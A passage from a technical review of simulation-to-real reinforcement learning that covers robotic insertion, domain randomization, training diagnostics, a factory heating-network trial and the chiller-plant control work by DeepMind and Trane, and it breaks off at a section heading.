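In the table, normalisation accounts for almost all the improvement. The other three changes helped somewhat without normalisation and made little difference with it. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the changes complement each other, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. Rescaling the voltage mattered more than rescaling the observations, probably because PPO's default settings start with random actions about one unit in size. One unit is full power after rescaling but only one volt out of 24 before it, so without rescaling the policy explores little of what the motors can do.

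Training on random targets may be more useful than this test suggests. The test uses the same sequence of targets that the original version trained on, so it doesn't measure how well a policy works on new ones.

With all four changes, the average in the voltage column was 21.5 V out of a possible 24, so the policy was running the motors near full power almost all the time and steering by switching direction. Control engineers call this bang-bang control. Nothing in training discouraged it, because the reward counted only the angle and simulated motors don't wear out. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to 0.25 times the standard deviation of the rescaled voltage over the past second. The average voltage fell by 80% and the error stayed the same.

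The hardware test used a new policy trained from scratch on the real beam, not one transferred from the simulator. The result therefore compares training in simulation with training on hardware and doesn't measure the simulation-to-production gap. Training on the hardware took 200,000 steps, nearly eight times as many as in simulation, and lasted about five and a half hours. The final policy was also slightly less accurate. There was only one hardware run, so some of the difference from simulation could be chance.

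### Insertions that real parts would block

Robotic assembly tests the gap between simulator and hardware more directly, because researchers usually train a policy in simulation and then run the same policy on a robot. In a typical task, a robot arm has to fit a peg into a hole, a gear onto a shaft or a plug into a socket, often with less than a millimetre of clearance.

Contact between such parts is hard to simulate. The simulator advances in small time steps, and during a step one part can move slightly into another before the simulator calculates the force that pushes them apart. Detailed shapes also touch at many points, 1,000 to 10,000 for a pair of parts according to *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Simulators fast enough for training therefore allow some overlap, and a policy can learn to exploit it. If the policy presses a peg against the rim at the right angle, the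 peg may pass through solid material into the hole. The reward function is right to reward an inserted peg, but the simulation is wrong, because a real peg would have stopped at the rim.

Tang and colleagues, a group from NVIDIA and four universities, reduced the value of such experience in training. For each episode, their method works as follows:

1. Pick 1,000 points on and inside the held part.
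2. Use the simulated positions of both parts to work out where these points lie relative to the socket.
3. For every point inside the socket's solid material, measure the distance to the nearest surface. The largest distance in the episode is the overlap depth d.
4. If d is more than 1 mm, leave the episode's return out of the policy update.
5. Otherwise, multiply the return by

$$w(d) = 1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{d}{\epsilon_d}\right)$$

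The constant ε_d sets how quickly the weight falls as overlap increases. If it were 1 mm, an episode with 0.1 mm of overlap would keep 90% of its return, one with 0.5 mm would keep 54%, and one just below the limit would keep 24%. The discount matters because the limit is loose. The holes were only 0.5 to 0.6 mm wider than the pegs, so an episode with 0.9 mm of overlap could easily contain an insertion that real parts would block. The discount works only when returns are positive, because shrinking a negative return would reward deeper overlap.

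In simulated tests with 5,000 trials per version, policies trained with both parts of the method, the limit and the discount, succeeded 85 to 88% of the time, even when the researchers counted only insertions with less than 0.5 mm of overlap. Policies trained with only one part or neither succeeded less than 40% of the time. Using both parts also gave the highest success rate when the researchers counted every insertion, regardless of overlap. Avoiding false contact therefore seems to have made the task easier to learn, as well as making the results more realistic.

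The reward mattered just as much. Assembly rewards commonly measure how close a few points on the part are to their target positions. If all the points lie along the peg's axis, the reward doesn't depend on rotation about that axis, even though a rectangular peg has to be turned the right way. With this reward, the success rate was 15%. Placing points along three axes raised it to 54%, and measuring the distance between the part's whole surface and its final position raised it to 89%.

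Only one form of curriculum helped. When training began with the peg partly in the hole and moved the starting position upward in stages, the success rate was 32%, compared with 67% without a curriculum. The policy had apparently become too specialised in finishing insertions that were already under way. The success rate reached 89% when every stage included starts from above the hole and the researchers gradually removed the easiest starts.

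On the real robot, Tang and colleagues tested insertion alone and then the full sequence, in which the robot uses a camera to find a part, picks it up, carries it and inserts it.

| Parts | Insertion only | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pegs | 46 of 60 (77%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Gears | 37 of 40 (93%) | 39 of 40 (98%) |
| Electrical plugs | 17 of 20 (85%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Total | 100 of 120 (83%) | 107 of 120 (89%) |

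The full sequence probably went better because the researchers made the insertion test unusually strict by adding errors of up to 2 mm to the target position. Most failures happened because a part slipped in the gripper or wedged in the hole. The policy had never trained on plugs and handled them using what it had learned from pegs.

Part of this success came from a correction the researchers added after training. Friction in the real joints stopped the arm short of the policy's targets, so the researchers added each new movement to the previous target instead of to the arm's actual position. As the shortfall accumulated, the arm pushed harder, which reduced the average positioning error to about 2 mm.

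Simulated contact can also be wrong in the opposite direction, blocking insertions that should succeed. Many simulators represent a hole by fitting convex blocks around it. *Blind Precise Assembly* (Bronars, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard methods leave some of this material inside the hole. In the paper's test, a perfectly centred peg that should have dropped through a plate stopped on the rim or jammed. If a policy is trained on such a hole, its correct insertions may never succeed. The paper's own generator builds the walls from exact pieces, and its only error is a little extra room at the corners.

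### Training on many simulators at once

Correcting known errors in a simulator leaves the unknown ones. Domain randomization addresses some of these, usually by drawing new simulator parameters at the start of each episode. If ξ stands for the parameters, such as friction and mass, and p(ξ) for the distribution that engineers choose for them, training maximises the average return over all these simulators:

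$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

*InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of variations. In each episode, the simulator draws new values for the friction of the parts and the stiffness of the arm, and shifts the reported position of the hole by a fixed error. It adds noise to the sensor readings at every step. It also rescales the force readings, because a real sensor may give higher or lower readings than the simulated one, and sets them to zero in some episodes so that the policy can't rely on them completely.

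Training across a range of parameter values protects against not knowing a parameter's exact value, provided the real value lies within the range. It does not protect against effects the simulator leaves out. For example, a policy trained with many levels of friction can still fail on a part with a burr on its edge.

The main drawback of training on varied parts is that it can make the robot too cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm push inserts 99% of high-friction parts but only 60% of low-friction ones, which it tends to tilt, while a gentle push inserts 85% of both. If training includes both kinds equally often, the firm push averages 79.5%, so the robot learns the gentle one. If all the real parts turn out to have high friction, its success rate will be 14 percentage points lower than with the firm push.

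A policy that can distinguish the two kinds of part avoids this loss by applying the right push to each. This is a good reason to give the policy force readings or a short history of its own movements.

Wide parameter ranges can also include cases that no policy could solve. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) gives a simple example in which an agent must estimate its position from a signal that gets noisier with distance from a few fixed points. Far enough from those points, the task is impossible and training is wasted. The paper's method learns which parameter values to sample, and the researchers also applied it to gear insertion. However, it may undersample hard but solvable cases that the real system could still produce.

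The evidence that randomization helps is weaker than its popularity suggests. Tang and colleagues chose not to vary friction or other dynamics because they thought they knew them well enough and because varying them can reduce precision. Ma and colleagues varied them and had better results on the real robot, but they also used a force sensor, a different reward and different parts.

The results in *AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a workflow for training humanoid robots, are similarly hard to interpret. A dancing policy at first failed even in a second simulator. It worked on the real robot after the team added more randomization and a penalty for jerky movement, but they made both changes together, so their effects can't be separated.

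### Insertion and gear meshing in 2025 and 2026

Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) state in *SPARR* that industry typically requires a 95% success rate. They chose ten assembly tasks in which policies succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation. On the real robot, the same policies succeeded 65 to 80% of the time in the four tasks for which the paper gives exact figures.

They then let the robot practise for half an hour per task. The policy trained in simulation stayed fixed, and a second policy learned to add small corrections to its movements, using camera images and force readings. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. After this practice, success rates were 95 to 100% across the ten tasks.

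Guo and colleagues tested each policy 20 times, which is too few to show that it meets the 95% standard. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95% would take 59 successes in a row. The method also needs a simulated policy that sometimes succeeds, because the second policy learns from those successes.

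Ma and colleagues reached similar rates without training the policy on the robot. They designed their reward to stop the policy from pushing down too early. It rewards horizontal alignment, rotation and depth, but the depth reward shrinks as the horizontal error grows and disappears if the rotation is too far off. In simulation, this led to 98% success on a hexagonal hole. With a reward based on marked points, success stayed near zero unless the researchers first trained the policy on a shallower target.

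The policy also receives the force on the robot's fingertips. On real holes 0.02 mm wider than the peg, policies with force readings succeeded in 75 of 80 trials and policies without them in 45. A single policy trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 152 of 160 trials (95%) at inserting USB plugs, power connectors and electric-vehicle connectors and at meshing gears.

They also compared their policies with hand-written controllers in simulation. Four standard methods, such as moving the peg in a spiral until it drops, succeeded in 20 to 29% of trials. The learned policy succeeded in 92% with force readings and 72% without. One of the hand-written methods used the same force readings, so better sensing doesn't explain the whole difference. But the researchers set up the hand-written controllers themselves, and an assembly engineer might have tuned them better. The robot also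 had some help in the real tests. A person had already guided the arm to each hole to record its position, and the part started in the gripper.

Without this help, success rates are lower. Bronars and colleagues gave their policy only the recent movements of the robot's joints, with no camera, force sensor or hole position. The peg started on the surface, at most a few centimetres from the hole, and the policy found the hole by touch. It succeeded in 173 of 237 real trials (73%). The rate was 73 to 80% for pegs within the range of the training parts, and 66% for both a tighter fit and a larger peg outside that range. The paper reports gear meshing and nut threading only in simulation.

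Larger parts are also hard to insert reliably. In *Visual Sim-to-Real Learning for Robotic Insertion under Geometric Variations* (2026), a camera-guided robot placed steel reinforcing bars in a rack in 137 of 150 trials (91%), compared with 95 to 97% in simulation.

A policy's average success rate may not show how easily it fails when something in the workspace changes. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) tested this with real gears. The researchers moved the camera 2 cm to the side, as someone in a factory could do while cleaning it. A policy that relied on estimated positions fell from 90% success to 10%, while their own policy, which combined several types of sensor data, fell only from 100% to 90%.

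All these results come from laboratories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-level scale that runs from simulation only (level 0) to commercial products (level 5). These results would count as level 1 or 2.

### When the robot wrongly reports success

A policy's own estimate of success can be badly wrong. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, trained assembly policies that also predict whether they have succeeded, so that the robot can stop when the task is done. Siani (2026), in *From Simulation to Real-World Assembly*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, adapted this system to mesh gears with a different robot arm. The policy reached a 96.4% success rate in training.

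Siani then rebuilt the simulated scene outside the training software and ran ten trials from each of three starting positions. The policy signalled success with more than 99% confidence in all 30 trials, but the gear was in place in only 17. All ten signals were false from the hardest position, which was close to the edge of the training range. The policy also falsely signalled success on the real robot when a gear jammed against its neighbours.

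### Warning signs during training

Zhao and colleagues list several signs that training is going wrong, including a reward that keeps rising while task success stalls, which they treat as evidence of reward hacking. For example, a policy rewarded for moving a peg closer to the bottom of a hole can earn more by pressing harder on the rim, without ever inserting the peg. The reward curve alone would not show this failure, so they advise tracking a separate measure of task success and regularly watching videos of the policy.

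Another sign is that episodes become very short. If most rewards are negative, a policy can improve its score by ending the episode early. Zhao and colleagues call agents that do this "suicidal". For example, if an agent loses 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, it loses about 100 points by continuing indefinitely, so it scores better by falling over if that ends the episode with a penalty of 50.

In the waste-sorting simulator, the policy had less reason to end an episode early, because after an overflow it lost the positive rewards it could still have earned. A cooling policy that is penalized for every kilowatt-hour receives only negative rewards. If its simulator ends an episode whenever a room gets too hot, the best strategy could be to overheat a room early. Schäfer and colleagues guarded against this on the helicopter by multiplying the final error by the number of steps left when the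 beam tilted too far.

A larger penalty also works, but the size it needs to be depends on the task and can change during training. Zhao and colleagues instead set the last reward of a failed episode to

$$\hat{r}_T = r_T + \gamma V(s_T) - \sigma$$

Here V(s_T) is the value network's prediction of the return from continuing, and σ is a constant, set to 5 in all tasks. Failing is therefore always worse than the predicted return from continuing. On a task in which a robot learns to stand up, this method led to fewer failures than a hand-tuned penalty and less variation between five training runs. Its weakness is that errors in the network's predictions feed back into training.

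Before training starts, Zhao and colleagues move every joint to its limits to check that it turns the right way, confirm that the robot stands still when it receives no commands, and check that each part of the reward responds as intended. These checks take minutes and can save days of computing. Zhao and colleagues also advise training with at least five random seeds before drawing conclusions.

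For the move to hardware, they recommend penalising abrupt commands directly, as Schäfer and colleagues did with voltage. A simulator with too much damping can make abrupt commands look smooth, so the problem appears only on the real machine. If the hardware still behaves very differently from the simulation, they advise correcting the simulator instead of adjusting the reward to compensate. This advice comes mostly from experience with two humanoid robots. They judged success on the real robots by eye because they had no equipment to measure the movements.

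## A factory heating network: better in simulation, worse in operation

A heating network, unlike a robot arm, takes hours to return to its starting state, so one trial of a controller lasts days and researchers can run only a few. The ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt has a heating network that supplies its production machines and building. Lademann and colleagues analysed a trial there in which a policy trained in a simulator replaced the factory's control rules. In simulation, the policy lowered operating costs by 18%. In the real network, costs were about 4% higher than under the rules, and the water fell further below the temperature the factory needed.

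The factory has three heating and cooling networks. The researchers chose this one because the weather hardly affects it, which removes a common obstacle to comparing two controllers. They also controlled the heat demand, the electricity use of other machines and the production schedule, so both controllers worked under the same conditions.

### The network and its rules

Two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce both heat and electricity, and a condensing boiler burns gas to produce only heat. The factory uses the electricity or sells it to the grid, so running the units pays best when electricity is expensive. If the factory doesn't need the heat then, an insulated tank, the active storage, can hold it for later. The controller decides when to charge and discharge this tank. It can't directly operate a second tank, the buffer storage, which sits between the heat producers and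 the consumers.

During production, the water at the top of the buffer should be at 70 °C. When only the building needs heat, 55 °C is enough.

The existing rules work like a thermostat, switching a machine on when the water gets too cool and off when it gets too warm, with a gap between the two thresholds to prevent constant switching. *ThermalSystemsControlLibrary* (Borst, Frank and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of the factory's heating system in which each machine has slightly different thresholds, which determine the order in which the machines start.

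The policy makes these decisions every 180 seconds. For each heat and power unit and for the boiler, it chooses off or one of two preset temperatures. For the active storage, it chooses to discharge, do nothing or charge, always at a fixed minimum setting. Four devices with three options each give 81 possible actions. The researchers derived this short list from the existing rules, trading some possible improvement for steadier operation.

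An action mask keeps each heat and power unit running for at least three hours (60 consecutive steps) once it has started. This is stricter than the manufacturer's requirement that runs last three hours on average. The mask also makes mistakes last longer. If the policy starts a unit just before demand drops, the unit still has to run for three hours, and the network has to absorb the heat.

The rules serve as the fallback controller. They take over if the water in the middle of the buffer leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C during production, or 40 to 85 °C otherwise, and the policy resumes once the temperature is back in range. These limits are so wide compared with the target that the top of the buffer could stay 10 °C too cool all day without triggering the fallback. The fallback therefore protects against dangerous temperatures but not against a poor supply of heat.

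### Putting a price on cool water

The researchers wanted low costs, a reliable supply, high efficiency, little wear and low emissions. These goals partly conflict. They combined costs with several penalties in a *weighted sum*, which in outline looks like this:

$$r_t = -\left(C^{\text{el}}_t + C^{\text{gas}}_t + C^{\text{maint}}_t\right) - w_T D_t - w_S N_t - w_R M_t - w_E E_t$$

The terms in brackets are the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance in that step, minus income from the units' electricity. D_t measures how far the temperature is from where it should be, N_t counts machines switched on, M_t counts runs shorter than the minimum, and E_t is 1 if the training episode ends early.

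Each weight sets a price in euros on something that has no market price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that w_T is €0.10 per degree per step. Water that is 2 °C too cool for an hour, or 20 steps, then incurs a penalty of €4. If running the boiler for that hour costs €1.50, the policy will run it. With w_T at €0.03, the penalty is only €1.20, and the policy will leave the water cool.

Lademann and colleagues left the monetary terms unchanged and set the other weights relative to them, using the behaviour of the existing rules as a reference. An operator can recognise the resulting weights as realistic. But the rules' behaviour also reflects old habits and caution, so weights that reproduce the same compromises may not be the ones an operator would choose today.

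A weighted sum also lets a large enough saving make up for any shortfall. An operator whose process fails below 65 °C needs a hard limit instead, because no saving would justify dropping below that temperature.

### A simulator within 6%

The researchers calibrated the simulator's uncertain parameters, such as heat losses, against measurements. A common way to do this is to search for the parameters θ that make the simulated values y^sim as close as possible to the real ones, within a plausible range for each parameter:

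$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta_{\min} \le \theta \le \theta_{\max}} \sum_t \left(y^{\text{sim}}_t(\theta) - y^{\text{real}}_t\right)^2$$

Lademann, Clement and colleagues describe an earlier version of the simulator in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*. Over 24 hours, it underestimated the real network's electricity use by 13.3% and its gas use by 11.6%. The version used to train the policy had errors of 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days.

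Several of the calibrated parameters ended at the edge of their permitted range, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements. Suppose engineers let the heat loss of a pipe vary between 5 and 15 watts per degree and the search settles on exactly 15. A higher value would probably fit the data better. The range may be too narrow, or the model may leave out a valve that loses heat and compensate with a high loss from the pipe. In the second case, the simulator will be accurate as long as the pipe and the valve are in use together, but wrong when a new policy uses one without the other.

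Accurate totals can also hide large errors in temperature. If a tank is well mixed and has heat capacity C, and e(τ) is the difference between the simulated and real flow of heat into it, then the simulated temperature is wrong at time t by

$$\Delta T(t) = \frac{1}{C}\int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau$$

A check of accumulated energy tests only the final value of an integral like this one, but the temperature depends on the integral's value at every moment before the end of the test.

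In an invented example, a 20-kilowatt unit heats a 1,000-litre tank, which needs about 1.16 kilowatt-hours of heat to warm by one degree. In the simulator, the unit delivers full heat as soon as it starts. In the plant, it starts delivering 15 minutes later and stops 15 minutes later. The total heat delivered is the same, so the error in accumulated energy is zero. But during the run the real tank is missing 5 kilowatt-hours, which makes it about 4.3 °C cooler than the simulated one. That difference is about as large as the shortfall that the policy produced in operation.

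The position of the heat matters too, because hot water floats on cool water and the researchers judge the supply by the temperature at the top of the tank. A tank with its top half at 75 °C and its bottom half at 55 °C holds as much heat as one at 65 °C throughout, but its top is 10 °C hotter. A simulator that gets the layers wrong can therefore match the gas meter readings and still represent the supply poorly.

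The test of the earlier version used the existing rules to control both the simulator and the plant, so it didn't cover situations that only a learned policy would create.

### Ninety simulated days and three real ones

The simulated comparison covered 90 days, and the real one covered three days per controller. The measure of wear is the heat and power units' average run length, since each start adds wear.

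| Measure | Better if | Rules, simulated | Policy, simulated | Rules, real | Policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | lower | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | lower | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | higher | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run (hours) | higher | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | lower | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
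| Total reward | higher | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The policy did better than the rules on everything except wear in simulation, but in operation it did worse on everything except emissions, where its advantage shrank from 9% to 1.4%. Its total penalty in operation was about three times that of the rules. Costs differed by only 4%, so most of the gap in penalty came from the non-monetary terms, and Lademann and colleagues attribute this gap to the shortfall in temperature.

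In simulation, the policy's average run was less than a third as long as that of the rules, so it started the units about three and a half times as often for the same number of running hours. The mask guaranteed runs of at least three hours, and many must have ended soon afterwards. The reward included a penalty for switching machines on, but at the chosen weight the policy gained more elsewhere than it lost through extra starts. An engineer who looked only at the total reward would have seen a clear improvement and missed the extra wear. Whether the policy was actually better depends on how much each start costs in repairs.

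In operation, the policy's runs were almost as long as those of the rules, so the gap in wear nearly closed, although Lademann and colleagues list wear among the measures on which the policy looked less promising in the plant. Three days allow only six or seven runs of this length per unit, too few to conclude much either way.

The policy's efficiency was almost the same in simulation and in operation, at about 72%. The rules' efficiency rose from 69.7% in simulation to 74.7% in operation, and this alone reversed the order of the two controllers, so the reversal is not a failure of the policy. Either the simulator underestimates how well the rules run the network, or these three days suited the rules unusually well.

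Simulating the same three days from the same starting temperatures would help to explain the policy's loss in the plant. If the policy won in that simulation, the loss would point to errors in the simulator. If it lost there too, the 90-day average would have hidden a kind of day on which it does badly. The table doesn't include this comparison, but the data needed for it may already be public. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) provides demand and price data from August 2024 to December 2025, along with the measurements from the experiments.

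### Constant charging and discharging

In both settings, the policy never used the second heat and power unit. It used the active storage constantly, switching often between charging and discharging, so the storage worked as an extension of the buffer. This spreads each change over more water, so the temperature moves more slowly and the network is easier to keep stable. But the storage never holds a large amount of heat for long, so the policy can't make much use of changing electricity prices.

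Borst and colleagues simulated a very different use of the same kind of storage. Their hand-written strategy charged the tank fully while the machines were running, then used it to meet the factory's whole heat demand from 6:30 in the morning to 5 in the afternoon. This cut the number of times machines switched on and off in a day from 14 to 2, compared with a strategy that used only the buffer. The result comes from one simulated day with a different pattern of demand, but it suggests that the tank is large enough to store heat for use many hours later.

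Lademann and colleagues suggest three connected reasons why the policy didn't learn to do this: it had no forecasts, the reward may have given too little weight to long-term costs, and the discount factor gave too little weight to the future.

The policy received the current electricity price but no forecast of prices or demand. When the price is high, the best action depends on whether it will rise further in the next few hours. The policy could have been given better information. The factory's tariff follows the day-ahead market, which sets each day's prices the day before, and Zink and Lademann published data from a study of heat-demand forecasting on this same network.

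The policy also lacked an exact measure of the heat in the tanks, because each tank has only three temperature sensors, at the bottom, middle and top. If the top sensor of a 1,000-litre tank reads 75 °C and the middle one 50 °C, the boundary between hot and cool water could be anywhere between them. If a third of the tank's volume lies between the two sensors, the stored heat is uncertain by nearly 10 kilowatt-hours, about half an hour of output from a 20-kilowatt unit. Engineers call this *partial observability*. Different states of the plant produce the same readings, so the policy has to treat them alike even if they require different actions.

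Some of the information the policy lacked was available. Sensors in the network also measure each machine's heat output and its gas and electricity use, but the researchers left these measurements out of the policy's inputs because few factories have so many sensors. This makes the result more relevant to ordinary plants, but the policy might have performed better on this network with the extra measurements.

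**Delayed rewards.** Storing heat costs money now and saves money hours later. Suppose that running a unit and storing its heat costs €1.00 more than the electricity earns, and that the stored heat saves €1.50 of gas eight hours later. The profit is €0.50, but training discounts the saving over 160 steps.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Weight after 8 hours | Discounted saving |
|---|---|---|---|
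| 0.99 | 5 hours | 20% | €0.30 |
| 0.997 | 17 hours | 62% | €0.93 |
| 0.999 | 50 hours | 85% | €1.28 |
| 0.9997 | 1 week | 95% | €1.43 |

With γ at 0.997, storing the heat still looks like a loss even though the horizon is twice as long as the delay. The policy would learn to avoid storing it, which is correct under its training objective.

The obvious remedy is a γ very close to 1, but the return then adds up thousands of steps of changing prices and demand, which makes it hard to tell which actions made the difference. The researchers trained on simulated weeks to cover both daily price cycles and the differences between weekdays and weekends. They used an automatic search to choose γ and compared the candidates by their undiscounted return, so that a low γ could not make a short-sighted policy score better. They still suspect that the selected γ was too low.

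Another objective avoids the choice altogether. It maximises the average reward per step over an indefinitely long run:

$$\rho(\pi) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

A euro saved tomorrow then counts as much as a euro saved now, which suits a plant that runs all year. Lademann and colleagues think this approach looks promising for heating networks, but note that researchers have hardly explored it.

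If the penalty for wrong temperatures is high compared with energy costs, using the storage to damp every fluctuation may earn the most reward, which would explain the policy's behavior. The simulated results fit this explanation reasonably well, since the policy reduced both the temperature shortfall and the costs without exploiting prices.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers report no experiments that separate them, such as retraining with price forecasts and changing nothing else. The explanations also depend on each other, because a forecast for the evening and a horizon long enough to include it are each of little use without the other.

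Exploration could also be a cause, as it probably was for the waste-sorting policies that emptied containers too soon. Random choices every three minutes will almost never charge the tank for several hours in a row. The mask keeps the heat and power units running for at least three hours after each start, but no similar rule keeps the storage charging or discharging. A longer minimum charging time, or a separate "charge until full" action, would be easy to test.

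Lademann and colleagues point out that operators may also distrust a policy that behaves so differently from the rules they know, even if it performs well.

### What three days can establish

The trial shows that the policy could run a real heating network for three days without making it unstable.

It also gives fairly good evidence that the policy supplied cooler water than the rules. The two real trials began with different tank temperatures, and a cold start would worsen the result of whichever controller had it, but that effect fades. If the shortfall is a simple average over time, the extra 2.4 °C over three days is equivalent to water being 20 °C too cool for more than eight hours. Reheating a tank shouldn't take nearly that long, so the starting state probably explains only a small part of the difference.

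The evidence on costs is much weaker. If the tanks hold 2,000 litres and start 20 °C warmer in one trial than in the other, they contain an extra 46 kilowatt-hours of heat. Consumers using 15 kilowatts on average would need 1,080 kilowatt-hours over three days, so the extra heat would cover about 4% of their demand. The difference in cost between the policy and the rules was also about 4%. Lademann and colleagues divide costs by energy to compare trials with different lengths and starting states, but this corrects fully for a warm start only if the calculation also includes the change in stored heat. We can conclude from the cost figures that the 18% saving from the simulation did not appear, but not that the policy is more expensive than the rules.

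Three days is also too short to cover most of what the policy trained for, such as a full week of demand or several weeks of different prices. With only one result per controller, the researchers can't tell how much the figures would vary if they repeated the trial.

These results come from a wider benchmark accepted by the journal *Advances in Applied Energy*. It also tested, in simulation and on the real network, model predictive control and a market-based controller in which the machines trade heat through automated bids. Model predictive control is an especially useful comparison because, like the learned policy, it depends on a model of the plant, but it needs no discount factor. If it kept its simulated advantage in operation, the policy's training would be the more likely cause of the policy's poor results there, whereas errors in the models would become a more likely explanation if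 both methods lost their advantage.

*Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control* (Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik, 2026) describes a longer trial in several neighbouring buildings on a district heating system. The policy learned without a detailed model of the buildings. Lademann and colleagues also plan to depend less on an accurate simulator, by using offline reinforcement learning. One reason is the results of their trial. Another is that machines lose efficiency, factories add equipment and tariffs change, and each time the engineers may have to recalibrate the simulator, search for new training settings and train the policy again.

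## Cooling two commercial buildings: learning in a plant that keeps changing

A policy that learns from the plant itself doesn't need a simulator that engineers have to keep recalibrating. DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems, tested this approach on two chiller plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other serving a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo and colleagues report that the plants used about 9% and 13% less energy than under Trane's rules. The published results for one trial cover 19 July to 1 November 2021, which is old for this field, but the team explains in unusual detail what went wrong and what it did about it.

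### Two loops of water

The chiller moves heat from the building's chilled water to a second loop, the condenser water, which carries it to cooling towers outdoors. There, some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. The towers work best in cool, dry weather. Engineers track these conditions with the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach in the current air. When it is low enough, some plants can use free cooling, switching off the chillers' compressors and relying on the towers alone.

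Using more electricity in the cooling towers can reduce the electricity the chillers need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chillers use 300 kW and the tower fans 40 kW. Running the fans harder raises their use to 60 kW, but the condenser water comes back colder, so the chillers need only 265 kW. The total falls from 340 to 325 kW. Beyond some point, the increase in fan power exceeds the reduction in chiller power. That point depends on the weather, which machines are running and the load, meaning the heat the plant has to remove.

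In the conditions that Luo and colleagues examined, the baseline controller kept the condenser-water setpoint fixed. The learned policy set it lower on average, and the plant used less power in total. The lower setpoints plausibly account for part of the savings. An engineer could partly copy this behavior with a hand-written rule that adjusts the setpoint to the weather.

At one site, the policy used 50 of the 176 available measurements to choose 12 settings every five minutes. These included a water temperature for each of three chillers, the flow of condenser water, and how many chillers, towers and pumps to run.

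### Choosing among 100,000 actions

The waste-sorting and heating policies used a neural network that mapped observations directly to an action. The controller in the Trane trials instead predicted the effects of many possible actions and then picked one.

Ten neural networks each take the 50 measurements and 12 settings as input and predict 25 numbers: the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes, and the most extreme value that each of 24 constrained measurements will reach in that time. The networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and receive the training data in different orders. Their predictions tend to be similar for situations that resemble the training data and to differ for others, so the spread of the predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty.

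At each step, the controller works as follows:

1. Generate candidate actions. Trying only four values for each continuous setting would already give about 10 million combinations. The program therefore builds each combination one setting at a time, drops it as soon as it breaks a fixed rule, and keeps at most about 100,000. It samples most densely around the current settings.
2. For every candidate, calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten networks' predictions.
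3. Drop the candidates that might break a limit. If a constrained measurement has an upper limit u, a candidate stays only if μ_c + ασ_c ≤ u.
4. In 95% of steps, choose the best remaining candidate after adding a penalty for uncertainty:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a}\left[\mu_E(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(a)\right]$$

5. In the other 5%, explore by choosing at random, with higher probabilities for candidates that have a low μ_E − ασ_E.

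μ_E and σ_E refer to predicted energy use, and the team set α to 1. Suppose the networks predict 400 kW for one candidate with a standard deviation of 30, and 410 kW for another with a standard deviation of 5. Normally the controller adds the standard deviation to each prediction, compares 430 with 415, and picks the second candidate. When exploring, it subtracts the standard deviation instead, compares 370 with 405, and picks the first, because an uncertain action might use less energy than predicted and will provide useful data either way.

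This procedure does not protect against a mistake that all ten networks share, because their outputs are then similar, so σ is small and the penalty has little effect.

The 15-minute horizon also limits what the policy can plan. To protect the machines, chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before switching one off, a controller has to predict whether the others can meet the load for that long. The team left this decision to hand-written rules and let the networks choose the remaining settings. They also left out the order in which the chillers start, because its effects take weeks to appear. The number of running chillers has a large effect on power use. In mild weather, two chillers used more power than one at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of heat), but less at 800 tons. Some of the measured saving may therefore come from better hand-written switching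 rules rather than from learning.

### Records in which the settings hardly change

Measurements every five minutes give about 300 samples a day, or roughly 10,000 a month. The facility managers expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks.

The team also had just under a year of records from the baseline controller. These records were much less useful than their number suggests, because the rules always responded to the same situation in the same way and often left a setting unchanged throughout. The problem is easy to write down. Suppose energy use depends on the state s and the action a through two unknown functions, and the rules always choose a = k(s). Then every record satisfies

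$$E = f(s) + g(a) = f(s) + g(k(s)) = h(s)$$

A network can learn h from the state alone and predict every record perfectly without learning anything about g. It will then give nearly the same prediction for every action, even though the controller chooses actions by comparing those predictions. Luo and colleagues found that their networks often made no use of the settings at all and still had low prediction errors.

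The problem persists in newer systems. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the cooling valves in hotels. The team first built a simulator that looked up similar moments in the building's records. The existing controller opens a valve when a room is hot, so open valves and hot rooms occur together in the data. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect of opening the valve. For 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use also fell as the valve opened, although the two rose and fell together in the raw data. The team added corrections but eventually dropped the simulator. The current controller learns every night from the recorded results of actions and has to stay close to the policy already in use.

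### Checking whether predictions respond to actions

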